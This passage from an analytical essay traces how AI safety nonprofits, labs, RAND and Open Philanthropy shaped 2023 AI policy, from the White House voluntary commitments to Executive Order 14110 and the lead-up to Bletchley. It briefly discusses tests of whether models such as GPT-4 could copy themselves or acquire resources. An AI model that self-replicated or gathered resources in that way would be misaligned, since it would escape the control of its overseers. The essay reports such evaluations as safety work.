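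These polls showed plenty of support in the spring of 2023 for doing something about AI, but little sign that voters were preoccupied with extinction. Voters' demands can therefore explain why governments wanted an AI policy. But neither those demands nor officials' earlier plans do much to explain the attention to loss of control, which more likely came from experts, companies and advocates who could reach officials directly.

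According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings about extinction made participants more concerned about catastrophes, but no less concerned about present harms. The polls may have stayed flat because most Americans never read either letter, or had already heard the same warnings elsewhere.

### Attention in the press and in parliaments

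*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published by 18 of the most visited English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it. There was a clear increase around the release itself, almost four months before the pause letter.

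Coverage also became more alarming. The researchers used software to label what each sentence about AI was describing, and the share of labels for warnings roughly tripled. Two people then read samples of sentences that involved danger. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT and about two thirds of those from after. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as fraud, but the share about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to about 30%.

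The pause letter and Hinton's resignation probably contributed to this change in tone, since both were warnings from well-known people and newspapers covered them widely. But the study can't separate their effect from that of ChatGPT or GPT-4, because it compares only two half-year periods. Ryazanov and colleagues make no causal claim. The extinction statement can hardly have affected their results, because their data end on 31 May, the day after its release.

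*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish press, found that articles about short-term risks increased sharply from January 2023, while articles about long-term risks, including extinction, increased only modestly. Most of the articles it studied made no argument about risk. The Swedish press may not be typical, but the finding fits the polls, in which worry about extinction was a fairly small part of a much broader unease.

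Legislators also talked about AI more. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* counted 2,175 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world in 2023, up from 1,247 in 2022, and 181 AI bills in the US Congress, up from 88. A later edition counted only 1,557 mentions for 2023, across 75 countries, so the number depends heavily on the counting method. Both editions give annual totals, which show that legislators' interest grew in the year after ChatGPT but not whether it jumped after either letter.

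### What governments did before each letter

Neither letter can have caused anything a government had already done. This is a hoop test, and it eliminates several possible effects.

Besides the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, governments had taken these steps before the pause letter:

- In 2021 the British government published a National AI Strategy. It was mostly about growth, with bias and jobs among its concerns, but a section at the end proposed future work on catastrophic risks.
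- In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of the most advanced computing chips to China.
- By January 2023 some American politicians had suggested a federal regulator for AI, which is why Monmouth asked about one.

The British government also published its white paper on AI regulation in March 2023, within days of the letter, so officials had presumably written it before the letter appeared. In it, the government acknowledged that foundation models might require changes to its plans but judged it "premature" to regulate them. ChatGPT had therefore made officials reconsider their plans before the letter could have, though not enough to change the policy.

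More happened between the two letters:

- In April Chinese regulators published draft rules for generative AI, which made providers liable for illegal content and required some of them to pass a security assessment.
- The British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models. Its stated purposes were "sovereign capabilities" and the adoption of safe and reliable models.
- In early May the lab chiefs had their meeting at the White House.
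- On 16 May the Senate subcommittee heard Altman.
- On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

The extinction statement came too late to cause any of these. The pause letter came early enough, but so did GPT-4, the Bing chatbot, and months of front-page news, so its timing is weak evidence that it had an effect. China's regulators had probably begun drafting before the letter appeared. The letter is slightly more likely to have influenced the British taskforce, though the taskforce's original purpose had more to do with growth than with the letter's concerns. It was only in June, after both letters, that Sunak turned the taskforce toward safety and appointed Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter.

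The change in how officials talked is harder to date. The roundup *2023* treats the contrast between two White House press briefings, held about two months apart that spring, as a striking illustration of how much more seriously officials had come to take AI risk. Both letters might have contributed to this shift, but so might Hinton and the labs' own lobbying. The contrast is therefore only weak evidence that the letters changed what officials could say without embarrassment.

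### The signers and the organisers

Critics can fairly object that any effect the extinction statement had came from the people who signed it. Few newspapers would have reported a sentence about extinction from a small San Francisco nonprofit. Roose's article in the New York Times opens with "a group of industry leaders", and only then names the Center for AI Safety. The lab chiefs also had other ways to make the same point. Altman had warned the Senate two weeks earlier, and Hinton had left his job to speak.

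Someone had to write the one-sentence statement and collect signatures, and the Center did both. It first showed the text to Hinton and a few other prominent experts. The text then reached the major labs, where some employees signed. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reported that the Center released the statement "after convincing major industry players to come out publicly". Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. That is an exaggeration in Altman's case, but it may well be true of less famous signers.

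The Center's choice of words probably mattered too. The pause letter had called for the labs to stop their most valuable work, and hardly anyone senior from the leading labs signed it. The statement made no demands of them, so competing chief executives could sign it at little risk to their own work. One of the labs would have found it harder to organise the same list, since its rivals would have hesitated to endorse its text and academics might have suspected a publicity exercise. A neutral organiser was therefore useful, even if the Center was not the only body that could have filled that role.

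The statement therefore needed both the organiser and the signers, much as Alice and Bob's project needed both donations. The Center had a large counterfactual influence on whether the statement existed, but a smaller one on governments, because the signers were already telling officials much the same thing. On 24 May, six days before the statement, the three lab chiefs met Sunak and discussed how severe the existential risk from AI might be.

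## The White House voluntary commitments of July 2023

On 4 May, before they met Sunak, Altman and Amodei joined the chief executives of Microsoft and Google, Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai, at a White House meeting with Vice President Harris and nine senior officials. President Biden dropped by, and eleven weeks later he announced the voluntary commitments. Neither side seems to have published its drafts, so the best evidence of who contributed what is the finished text, which is short enough to compare with what companies, officials and nonprofits were already doing or asking for.

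### From four companies to fifteen

The White House's (2023) published list of attendees at the May meeting includes nobody from a safety nonprofit. The discussion covered openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate their safety, and their security against attacks. Officials also asked the companies to act in line with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House had issued in October 2022, and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

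Developers agreed to some outside testing before any drafting began. According to the law firm Akin's *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs*, seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had promised by the day of the meeting to take part in a public evaluation of their systems in August at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas.

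Shivaram (2023), in *Biden and tech leaders announce commitments to manage artificial intelligence*, reported for NPR that the companies then worked with the White House on the commitments for ten weeks, which puts the start of the drafting around 12 May. Amazon, Meta and Inflection had also joined by the end. The administration consulted 20 foreign governments on the commitments and held listening sessions on AI with civil rights and union leaders. The July fact sheet lists no safety nonprofit among those consulted, but this is only weak evidence that none was consulted, since much advice to governments is private.

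The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), limits the commitments in two ways. Those about particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than any released at the time, so they did not cover GPT-4. The companies also intended to keep the commitments only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

When the eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the first limit so that the promises applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best one (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Under the July wording, a company well behind the leaders could have signed without the promises ever applying to its models.

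### Eight promises and three possible sources

The companies' existing practices are fairly well documented because GovAI researchers reviewed them that spring. The administration's earlier requests are in the May agenda, the NIST framework and the Blueprint, which sets out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives to automated decisions.

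The most useful source on the nonprofits' recommendations is *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023), a survey by the same GovAI researchers. It asked 92 experts whether they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI labs should do, and received 51 replies between 26 April and 8 May. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement, and 98% agreed with the most popular ones. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording contributed to the high agreement, since people can agree that labs should "commission third-party model audits" without agreeing on what an audit is.

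The survey is an imperfect record of what nonprofits wanted. The researchers chose people they considered experts, mostly in AI safety and governance, and 25 of the 51 respondents worked at AI labs. Some of the 50 statements also came from what labs were already doing or planning. A commitment that matches a statement in the survey may therefore have come from a lab.

| Promise | Companies before July 2023 | Earlier requests by the administration | Nonprofits (share agreeing in the GovAI survey) |
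|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test models before release, partly with outside experts | Already common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Blueprint; May agenda | Red teaming, 98%; tests for dangerous capabilities, 98% |
| 2. Share information about risks | Signs that labs told each other about releases | NIST framework, which the promise cites | Sharing security information, 92% |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | In their commercial interest | May agenda; security briefings for labs | Protection against espionage, 97% |
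| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | OpenAI had a bounty program | DEF CON evaluation, loosely | Bounty programs, 94% |
| 5. Mark AI-generated audio and images | Mostly new | Blueprint's notice principle, loosely | Not in the survey, but in the pause letter |
| 6. Publish reports on capabilities and limits | Some published similar papers | May agenda | Publishing internal risk assessments, 86% |
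| 7. Research bias, discrimination and privacy | Some research under way | Blueprint | Not in the survey |
| 8. Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | Some projects under way | No clear request | Not in the survey |

Most of the promises match all three sources at least loosely. Their wording is hardly any evidence of who proposed them, because it would look much the same whoever had. The promises that don't match all three sources are more informative.

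The eighth promise matches only the companies' priorities. It requires very little of them, since they were already advertising the work it commits them to support. The seventh best matches the administration's priorities. Two of the Blueprint's five principles are about bias, discrimination and privacy, while none of the 50 statements in the survey mentions these subjects. Some labs also researched them, but the administration had made them a written priority nine months earlier.

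The watermarking promise is harder to attribute because it had several possible sources, which makes it poor evidence for the influence of any one of them. According to *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, it was the one promise that companies could not easily claim to be keeping already. The Future of Life Institute had asked for watermarks in the pause letter, but China had required labels on generated media since January. Biden also had his own reasons. Fortune (2023) reported that Reed told the Associated Press the president had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog.

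The best evidence of nonprofit influence is that the first promise covers "the capacity for models to make copies of themselves". The companies agreed to give this danger "significant attention" in their testing, along with others such as weapons, cyberattacks and bias. In early 2023, few people outside AI safety research took self-copying seriously. It isn't in the GovAI survey, which gives misuse, manipulation and power-seeking as its examples of dangerous capabilities.

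It does resemble the work of ARC Evals, the testing team of the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit. Schuett and colleagues note that OpenAI commissioned the center to test GPT-4 before its release for risky behaviors such as persuasion and long-term planning. According to OpenAI's own report on GPT-4, published in March, the center also tested whether the model could replicate itself and acquire resources, and the model could not do so effectively.

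Self-replication is an unusual idea, so its appearance in both the Alignment Research Center's tests and the commitments is fairly strong evidence of a connection. It is much weaker evidence of how the idea reached the commitments. OpenAI had commissioned the tests and then helped to draft the commitments, so its staff could have suggested the item even if no official had heard of the Center. All three leading labs were also working on tests for dangerous capabilities by then, and might have thought of self-replication themselves.

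### Recommendations that the companies did not adopt

Measuring preference attainment also requires looking at what is missing. Large majorities in the GovAI survey supported four measures that would have restricted the labs more than most of the promises did:

- pausing development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities (92%)
- not releasing powerful models openly unless the lab can show that this is safe enough (84%)
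- registering large training runs with a government (78%)
- notifying a government before releasing a powerful model (73%)

The companies promised none of these, although they did agree to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments. Even where a promise covers the same subject as the survey, it can be weaker. For example, 88% of respondents wanted labs' security to rise with the power of their models until it matched that of intelligence agencies. The companies promised to protect unreleased weights about as well as their other most valuable trade secrets, which they already had good reason to do.

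Lab staff supported some of the measures missing from the commitments less than other respondents did. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average was 0.55 for notifying a government, against 1.23 for other respondents. The averages were 1.36 and 1.91 for pausing, and 0.87 and 1.32 for registering training runs. With so few respondents, none of these differences was statistically significant, but they are in the direction we would expect if the companies' preferences had decided what was left out.

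Open release is different, because lab staff supported limits on it almost as much as everyone else did. The seven companies that signed the commitments disagreed about it. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an article on GovAI's blog, Ee and O'Brien noted that Meta let people freely download some of its most advanced models while most of the others were more reluctant, so it was unsurprising that the seven had reached no common position. They also found nothing in the commitments about how test results should affect the decision to release a model.

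A voluntary agreement can only include what every signer will accept. Meta would not have needed to lobby against a limit on open release, because it could have declined to sign.

### Whether the companies wrote their own rules

Several critics at the time thought the companies had too much control. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that executives should be part of the conversation but "should not be leading" it. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, thought established firms could shape such agreements to their advantage while newcomers had no say. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) noted that the commitments had no benchmarks for judging success and did not cover copyright, training data or jobs. Axios also thought companies' pledges could become an excuse to delay the much tougher bills that members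 of Congress had recently drafted.

The creation of the Frontier Model Forum seemed to support the critics. On 26 July, five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced this industry body to identify best practices, support safety research and share information with governments. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023), published in Fortune, described it as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, and the White House commitments also both promise to support AI for addressing climate change, detecting cancer early and defending against cyber threats, in the same order and almost the same words.

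This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies had agreed in the second promise to "establish or join a forum" for safety standards, and founding one partly fulfilled that promise. The shared language could have come from either side, since the announcement came after the commitments. Still, four rival companies are unlikely to have set up a joint body in five days. They had probably planned it during the drafting of the commitments, in which case the second promise committed them to something they already intended to do.

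Officials described the commitments as a first step. In an interview reported in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, called them "a good start" but "just a start", and said legislation was needed. Another official told Axios that government and industry would have to "move fast and fix things" after seeing what social media did without safeguards. In September, when the second group signed, the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action".

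This defense is fairly convincing on the choice of a voluntary agreement, because Congress was divided and the White House could not pass a law by itself. Even the linguist Emily Bender, a critic, told Tech Brew (2023) that officials might have felt "stymied by the split Congress", though she also thought they wanted to look as if they were doing something. The defense is less convincing on the agreement's contents, because lack of time doesn't explain why the July text exempted every existing model or set no date for companies to report on their progress.

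The claim that the companies wrote their own rules is therefore true of the eighth promise, and probably of the limits on scope, but the material on bias and privacy looks more like the administration's work. The companies' greatest power was probably their ability to refuse, which kept out anything that would have burdened them much.

The signers' later behavior fits the view that the promises described what the leading companies already did, though not decisively. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signers, including Apple, which joined in 2024, on what they had publicly disclosed by the end of that year. The average was 53%. The six highest scorers, led by OpenAI at 83%, were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which by then included Meta and Amazon. However, large companies may also just publish more. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, which may partly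 reflect a sensible reluctance to describe one's defenses in public.

### What the nonprofits changed

The White House would very likely have obtained some commitments without the nonprofits. Officials called the first meeting, and the companies had their own reasons to cooperate. The Batch pointed out that growing demands for regulation gave them an incentive to accept voluntary limits while trying to shape any binding rules that might follow. The best argument that the nonprofits influenced whether the companies made commitments is that the pause letter may have prompted the May meeting. But GPT-4 could equally well have prompted it, and the White House's account of the meeting does not mention the letter.

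The case for influence on timing is even weaker. The extinction statement appeared on 30 May, more than two weeks after drafting began, so it can't have made officials start. It may have encouraged them to finish, but there is no sign that they sped up afterward.

The nonprofits probably influenced the content of the commitments, but only slightly and perhaps only through the labs. GovAI's survey came out in May, early enough for the drafters to use, but the promises that match it also match what labs were already doing. A nonprofit is the most likely original source of only one part of the text, the item on self-replication. If the Alignment Research Center hadn't tested GPT-4, the companies would probably have made the same eight promises, though the list of dangers to test for might have been one item shorter.

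## Who shaped Executive Order 14110

Biden's staff were already working on an executive order when he announced the voluntary commitments in July 2023. Most claims about outside influence on that order concern its rules for the largest models, in section 4.2, and most of them involve the RAND Corporation. RAND could have drafted all of section 4.2 without influencing Biden's decision to issue an order.

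### The decision to issue an order

Biden himself seems to have taken a close interest in AI. Fortune reported that his Cabinet discussed it at two meetings in the months before the order, that his council of science advisers also discussed it, and that he questioned technology executives and civil society advocates at several gatherings. On 26 October, four days before he signed the order, he went through the text with his aides in the Oval Office. They had set aside 30 minutes but took 70, even though that week also brought a mass shooting in Maine and a new speaker of the House.

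Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, was a central figure in the work on the order, which put him and the national security adviser jointly in charge of preparing a further memorandum on AI and national security. Reed said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone", and his examples included fake pictures of the president and his dog, and AI's bad poetry. Such things were easy for the public to see in 2023, and they have little to do with the loss of human control that safety nonprofits worried about. Reed may have picked examples that newspaper readers would recognise, so they are weak evidence of what moved the president, but they fit public alarm better than persuasion by nonprofits.

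An executive order was also a fairly obvious next step. Congress was divided, but a president can issue an order without it, and nobody could enforce the promises the companies had made. Some of the advocates Biden met may have come from safety nonprofits, and both open letters had appeared by then, but officials had enough reasons to act even without those meetings or letters.

The timing has other plausible explanations too. Biden signed the order two days before the Bletchley summit, which Vice President Harris attended, and the administration may have wanted something to show there. *By the Numbers* (2023), an analysis of the order by Stanford University's HAI institute, suggests that the short deadlines may reflect work that agencies had already begun, or a wish to get as much as possible done before Biden's term ended. This evidence is weak, but there is no comparable evidence that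 a nonprofit was the reason for the date.

Many people had some part in the order. In *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, Landers and Barr (2023) reported for ABC News that, according to aides familiar with the matter, former President Obama had helped. "Helped draft" can mean anything from making a few phone calls to writing pages of finished text, and it is just as vague when people say it about RAND.

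### How much of the order concerns catastrophic risk

Stanford HAI counted 150 requirements that the order placed on federal bodies. Of these, 23 (15%) concerned safety standards and testing, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Almost as many, 21, concerned hiring AI specialists into the government.

The 15% is probably too high as a measure of catastrophic risk, because it includes tasks such as a Treasury report on how banks should manage cybersecurity risks from AI. Section 4.3, which covers infrastructure and cyber defense, contains about seven such tasks. Without them, the share falls to roughly a tenth. The share is higher when measured by length. Section 4 takes up about a quarter of the order's 36 Federal Register pages, though some of that is about labeling AI-generated images and other synthetic content. A fair estimate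 is that a tenth to a fifth of the order concerned catastrophic risk. The reporting rule for large models, which has received most of the attention, takes up less than one page.

These shares may understate how much the White House cared about the subject. Stanford HAI found that 90% of the requirements in section 4 had a deadline, compared with 64% of those on civil rights and 50% of those on workers and on privacy. But much of the work with deadlines was paperwork. *On the Executive Order*, which was based on a reading of the whole text, concluded that the order "mostly demands a lot of reports", nearly all from within the government.

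Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, defended the order's breadth by comparing AI policy to a decathlon, in which "we don't get to pick and choose which events we do", according to Popular Science's *Here’s what to know about President Biden’s sweeping AI executive order* (2023).

### Civil rights, labor and privacy

The parts on civil rights are the easiest to trace because the order names their sources. It says the administration will build on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the NIST risk framework, and an order on racial equity that Biden signed in February 2023. Alondra Nelson oversaw the Blueprint as head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (TIME, 2023). Officials had therefore set out in the Blueprint what they wanted on discrimination a year before the order and before ChatGPT existed. Their own plans explain this part of the order better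 than any outside pressure in 2023.

Digital rights groups supported the same agenda. *Senate Hearing 118-25* (U.S. Senate, 2023) lists three witnesses at a Senate committee's hearing on AI on 8 March 2023. Alexandra Reeve Givens ran the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that works on civil liberties online. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had helped write the Blueprint while working under Nelson. The third was Jason Matheny, RAND's president. The hearing shows that civil rights advocates were heard in Washington alongside people worried about catastrophe, but it does not show which sentences of the order they influenced.

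There is less evidence about labor's influence. The order says that workers need a "seat at the table, including through collective bargaining", and that AI should not lead to undue surveillance or worse jobs. The White House had held listening sessions with union leaders before the July commitments, and the unions probably asked for protections like these. But Biden had supported unions throughout his career, and his staff could have written the passage without being asked.

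The order tells agencies to protect personal data, where appropriate with privacy-enhancing technologies, which are methods of analysing data without exposing the people in it. At the March hearing, Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, had recommended that the government require something similar in the AI systems it buys. Yet hardly anyone credits RAND with the order's privacy provisions, and many people in Washington were probably recommending the same thing. A resemblance between RAND's advice and other parts of the order is therefore not enough to show that RAND was responsible for them.

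### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring two kinds of report.

The order required developers of potential dual-use foundation models to report on their training, model weights and red-team tests. This duty applied as soon as a company showed "an intent to develop" such a model, so officials would hear about it before training was finished. Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

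The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" mainly by its dangerous abilities, which nobody can test before the model exists. Developers know roughly how much computation they plan to use, so a compute threshold of 10^26 operations for most models is a practical way to decide in advance who must report.

For clusters, the limit was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with all the machines in one data center and fast connections between them. The limits for models and clusters fit together:

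10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

No real cluster works at its theoretical maximum. At a third of that speed, training would take about five weeks, so the rule for clusters covered machines that could produce a model above the threshold in roughly a month. All these numbers were provisional, and the Commerce Department was supposed to replace them after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence.

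A president needs a statute to place duties on private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act to require these reports, on the grounds that the country needed a continuous supply of safe and reliable AI for its defense and infrastructure. He relied on a different law, and on a national emergency that Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks, to have Commerce propose rules for American cloud companies. The rules would require them to report when a foreigner used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

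Section 4.2 did not require permission to train or release a model, and it set no minimum security standard. Until NIST issued guidance, it did not require particular tests either. Developers only had to report the results of relevant tests they had chosen to run.

Much of this came from the July commitments. The companies had already promised to test their models and protect unreleased weights, and section 4.2 required them to report on both. The tests it lists include biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and "self-replication or propagation". Self-replication was the one item in the commitments that probably originated with a safety nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Its appearance in the order adds little evidence of nonprofit influence, since the drafters could have copied it from the commitments. Still, an idea from the fringes of AI research had reached a federal reporting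 rule within about seven months of OpenAI's report on GPT-4.

Section 4.2 went beyond the commitments by requiring reports on planned training and on clusters. In GovAI's survey, lab staff had been, if anything, less keen than other respondents on registering training runs with a government. This makes it hard to argue that the labs alone were behind the section. But the labs also had little reason to fight it, because no existing model had reached the threshold.

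### RAND's part in the drafting

In December 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND had played a key role in the order. Senator Cruz summarised that report in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the following September. According to his summary, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, and some of his colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order.

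RAND has described a smaller role. According to the same letter, a spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some of the provisions. In 2025 a spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that RAND's researchers had provided expertise when policymakers asked for it.

These accounts can all be true. Alstott and others could have sent drafts at the White House's request without Matheny's involvement, and one person may call a document a "substantial" draft while another calls it an initial recommendation. Everyone agrees that RAND advised officials on the order, but they disagree about how much of that advice the officials used.

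RAND's acknowledgment is the best evidence of its involvement. RAND works for governments of both parties and describes itself as nonpartisan, so it had good reason to play down its part in a controversial order and is unlikely to have invented one. Cruz's letter relies on Politico's report for nearly everything about the drafting, so it adds little. But anyone can check the letter's claim that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations Alstott had made to Congress.

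### Alstott's six recommendations

Before joining RAND, Alstott worked on technology and national security at the White House and managed research programs for the intelligence agencies. He testified before a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he warned that AI could soon help a lone attacker cause a pandemic, and recommended six actions.

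| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 of the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make owners of large clusters report them, secure them, and check who is running very large computations | Required reports, but only for much larger clusters; set no security standard; planned identity checks only for foreign cloud customers | Partial |
| 2. Require developers of models above 10^26 operations to protect them from theft and leaks | Used the same threshold, but only required developers to report what protection they had | Same threshold, weaker duty |
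| 3. Have these models independently assessed before training, during it and before release, and hold back unsafe ones | Required developers to report their own test results; gave nobody the power to hold a model back | Weak |
| 4. Create a safe harbor where companies and government can share safety problems | Created an advisory board on AI and critical infrastructure, but no safe harbor | Almost none |
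| 5. Require sellers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, to check who their customers are | Encouraged DNA sellers to check customers; made buying from sellers who comply a condition of federal life-science funding | Partial |
| 6. Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs | Encouraged screening, backed by the same funding condition; set no minimum length | Partial |

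Section 4 therefore covered the subjects of at least five of the six recommendations but adopted none of them in full. Cruz is right that the order and the testimony overlap, but he would be wrong to conclude that the White House did what Alstott asked.

The third recommendation was the most demanding. Alstott compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, and it would have given the government something close to a licensing system. Its absence from the order suggests that RAND did not control what went into it. Officials may have disliked the idea, or their lawyers may have advised that the Defense Production Act could not support it.

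Some of the overlap probably owes little to RAND. The order directed officials to draw on "existing United States Government guidance" when they wrote the framework for DNA screening, so the government already had a policy in this area. The testimony also omits much of section 4, including self-replication, the lower threshold for biological models, and a public consultation on models whose weights anyone can download. Alstott did not mention the Defense Production Act either. Without that law or a similar one, the White House could not have made companies report.

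Even a perfect match with the order would not show that the testimony influenced it. Alstott spoke less than six weeks before Biden signed, and two months after the White House had said publicly that it was developing an order. If he was already sending drafts to the White House, he may have been telling senators what he had told officials earlier. He may also have recommended some things because he knew they were likely to happen. The testimony alone can't show which of these happened. A RAND document from before the drafting was well advanced would be better evidence.

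### The 10^26 threshold

On 22 June, a month before the White House mentioned an order, Matheny asked a House committee to require reports on large computing clusters and on training runs above 10^26 operations (*Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). At the March hearing, he had suggested tracking advanced computing hardware but had not given a number.

| Source and date | Clusters | Training runs |
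|---|---|---|
| Matheny, 8 March | Track advanced hardware, no number | Not mentioned |
| Matheny, 22 June | Over 1,000 AI chips | Over 10^26 operations |
| Alstott, 19 September | Over 10,000 advanced AI chips | Over 10^26 operations |
| Order, 30 October | 10^20 operations per second, very roughly 100,000 chips | Over 10^26 operations |

The last figure for clusters is a conversion. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, could do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision then usual for training. A cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the order's limit, or half as many at a lower precision.

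RAND was using the figure four months before the order appeared, so the hypothesis that the threshold came from RAND passes a hoop test. The match would support the hypothesis more strongly if the drafters were unlikely to choose 10^26 by themselves. But Alstott described it as several times more than any existing AI system had used, so anyone who wanted a round number just above existing models would have been quite likely to pick it.

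If the drafters had a 90% chance of choosing 10^26 when working from RAND's text and a 40% chance otherwise, the match would raise the probability that they used RAND's text from 50% to 69%, or about 3.5 decibels of evidence. That is far from conclusive. RAND's admission that it made recommendations for the order is considerably stronger evidence. Together, they make RAND the most likely immediate source of the threshold, although Matheny may not have invented the figure and officials may have heard it from several people.

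The limit for computing clusters is evidence against RAND's influence. It rose about tenfold between Matheny's testimony and Alstott's, and about tenfold again in the order. If RAND's drafts used Alstott's number, somebody in the government raised it, which left far fewer companies with anything to report.

Other supposed matches are much weaker than the threshold. Fox News argued that the order mirrored the goals of effective altruism, the movement that many safety nonprofits and their funders belong to, citing the order's statement that using AI for good "requires mitigating its substantial risks". Almost any government's AI policy would include such a sentence, whoever advised on it.

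### Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND

RAND's work counts toward the AI safety nonprofits' influence only to the extent that Open Philanthropy's two gifts, which totaled $16 million, changed that work. Much of the money came too late to have affected the order.

The April gift of $5.5 million came early enough to affect the order. According to Good Ventures, it helped start a research fund meant to inform policymakers. That could well have included advice on an executive order. The October gift of $10.5 million probably came too late to matter, and Good Ventures says part of it went to purposes that had little to do with section 4, including RAND's graduate school and a new center for research on China. Good Ventures mentions neither Alstott nor the order in its description of either gift.

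Even the April gift can't explain Matheny's views, because he recommended tracking AI hardware on 8 March, before he received it. Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed by his earlier work in the intelligence agencies, at Georgetown and in the White House. It was therefore funding someone who already agreed with it, at least in part, to do more of the same work.

Without the April gift, RAND would probably still have advised on the order, perhaps with fewer staff or less preparation. It was already running four research centers for the federal government, and both Matheny and Alstott had recently worked in the White House, so officials who wanted help with a rule on computing clusters would very likely have thought of them. The gift could still have made a difference if it paid for people with time to write drafts.

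Cruz's letter also connects RAND to the labs. Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, and Tasha McCauley, who had a part-time post at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Cruz argued that the order would protect established AI companies, but the reporting rule is a poor example of such protection. Its main threshold covered only companies training a model larger than any then in existence, and the established companies were the closest to doing so.

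### Matheny, Buchanan and CSET

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published documents about an earlier connection between Open Philanthropy and the White House. Matheny held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. While there, he hired Buchanan, who directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, the Georgetown center Matheny had founded.

Matheny brought Buchanan from Georgetown to the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow specialists from universities and other institutions. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. So although Open Philanthropy had supplied nearly all of CSET's funding, taxpayers covered the cost of Buchanan's work in the White House.

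Critics regard the arrangement as a conflict of interest, partly because of Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had taken leave from his professorship to serve. He also pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

The documents contain little about the executive order. Matheny left the White House five months before ChatGPT came out and more than a year before Biden signed the order. The newspaper's main example of a policy that Buchanan pushed for and Anthropic supported is the restriction of chip exports to China. The government first adopted those controls in 2022, but the newspaper cites a letter defending them that Anthropic wrote in 2025, after Trump had returned to office. The letter is hardly evidence that Anthropic was behind the policy.

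The hiring matters more as an example of influence through appointments, which studies of lobbying easily miss. If Buchanan already thought by 2023 that the government should keep track of the largest models, nobody had to persuade him. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET, where he and Matheny worked on such questions, and without that money the center would probably have been much smaller or not existed.

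Open Philanthropy's share of the credit depends on what Matheny and Buchanan would have done without CSET. Matheny had directed the intelligence agencies' advanced research arm and served on a national commission on AI. Buchanan was a Georgetown professor with expertise in cybersecurity. Both would still have been plausible candidates for government posts, though perhaps not the same ones, and they might have known each other less well. If Open Philanthropy helped shape section 4, it probably did so less through the $16 million it gave RAND in 2023 than through the $97 million it had given CSET years earlier.

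## How the Bletchley summit and its declaration came about

In June 2023, Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety, about ten weeks after his government had published a white paper calling rules for foundation models "premature". GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience both advised British officials that year, so Bletchley is one of the likelier cases of nonprofit influence. But the heads of three frontier labs had also met Sunak, and he had his own reasons for wanting a summit.

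### From growth to safety

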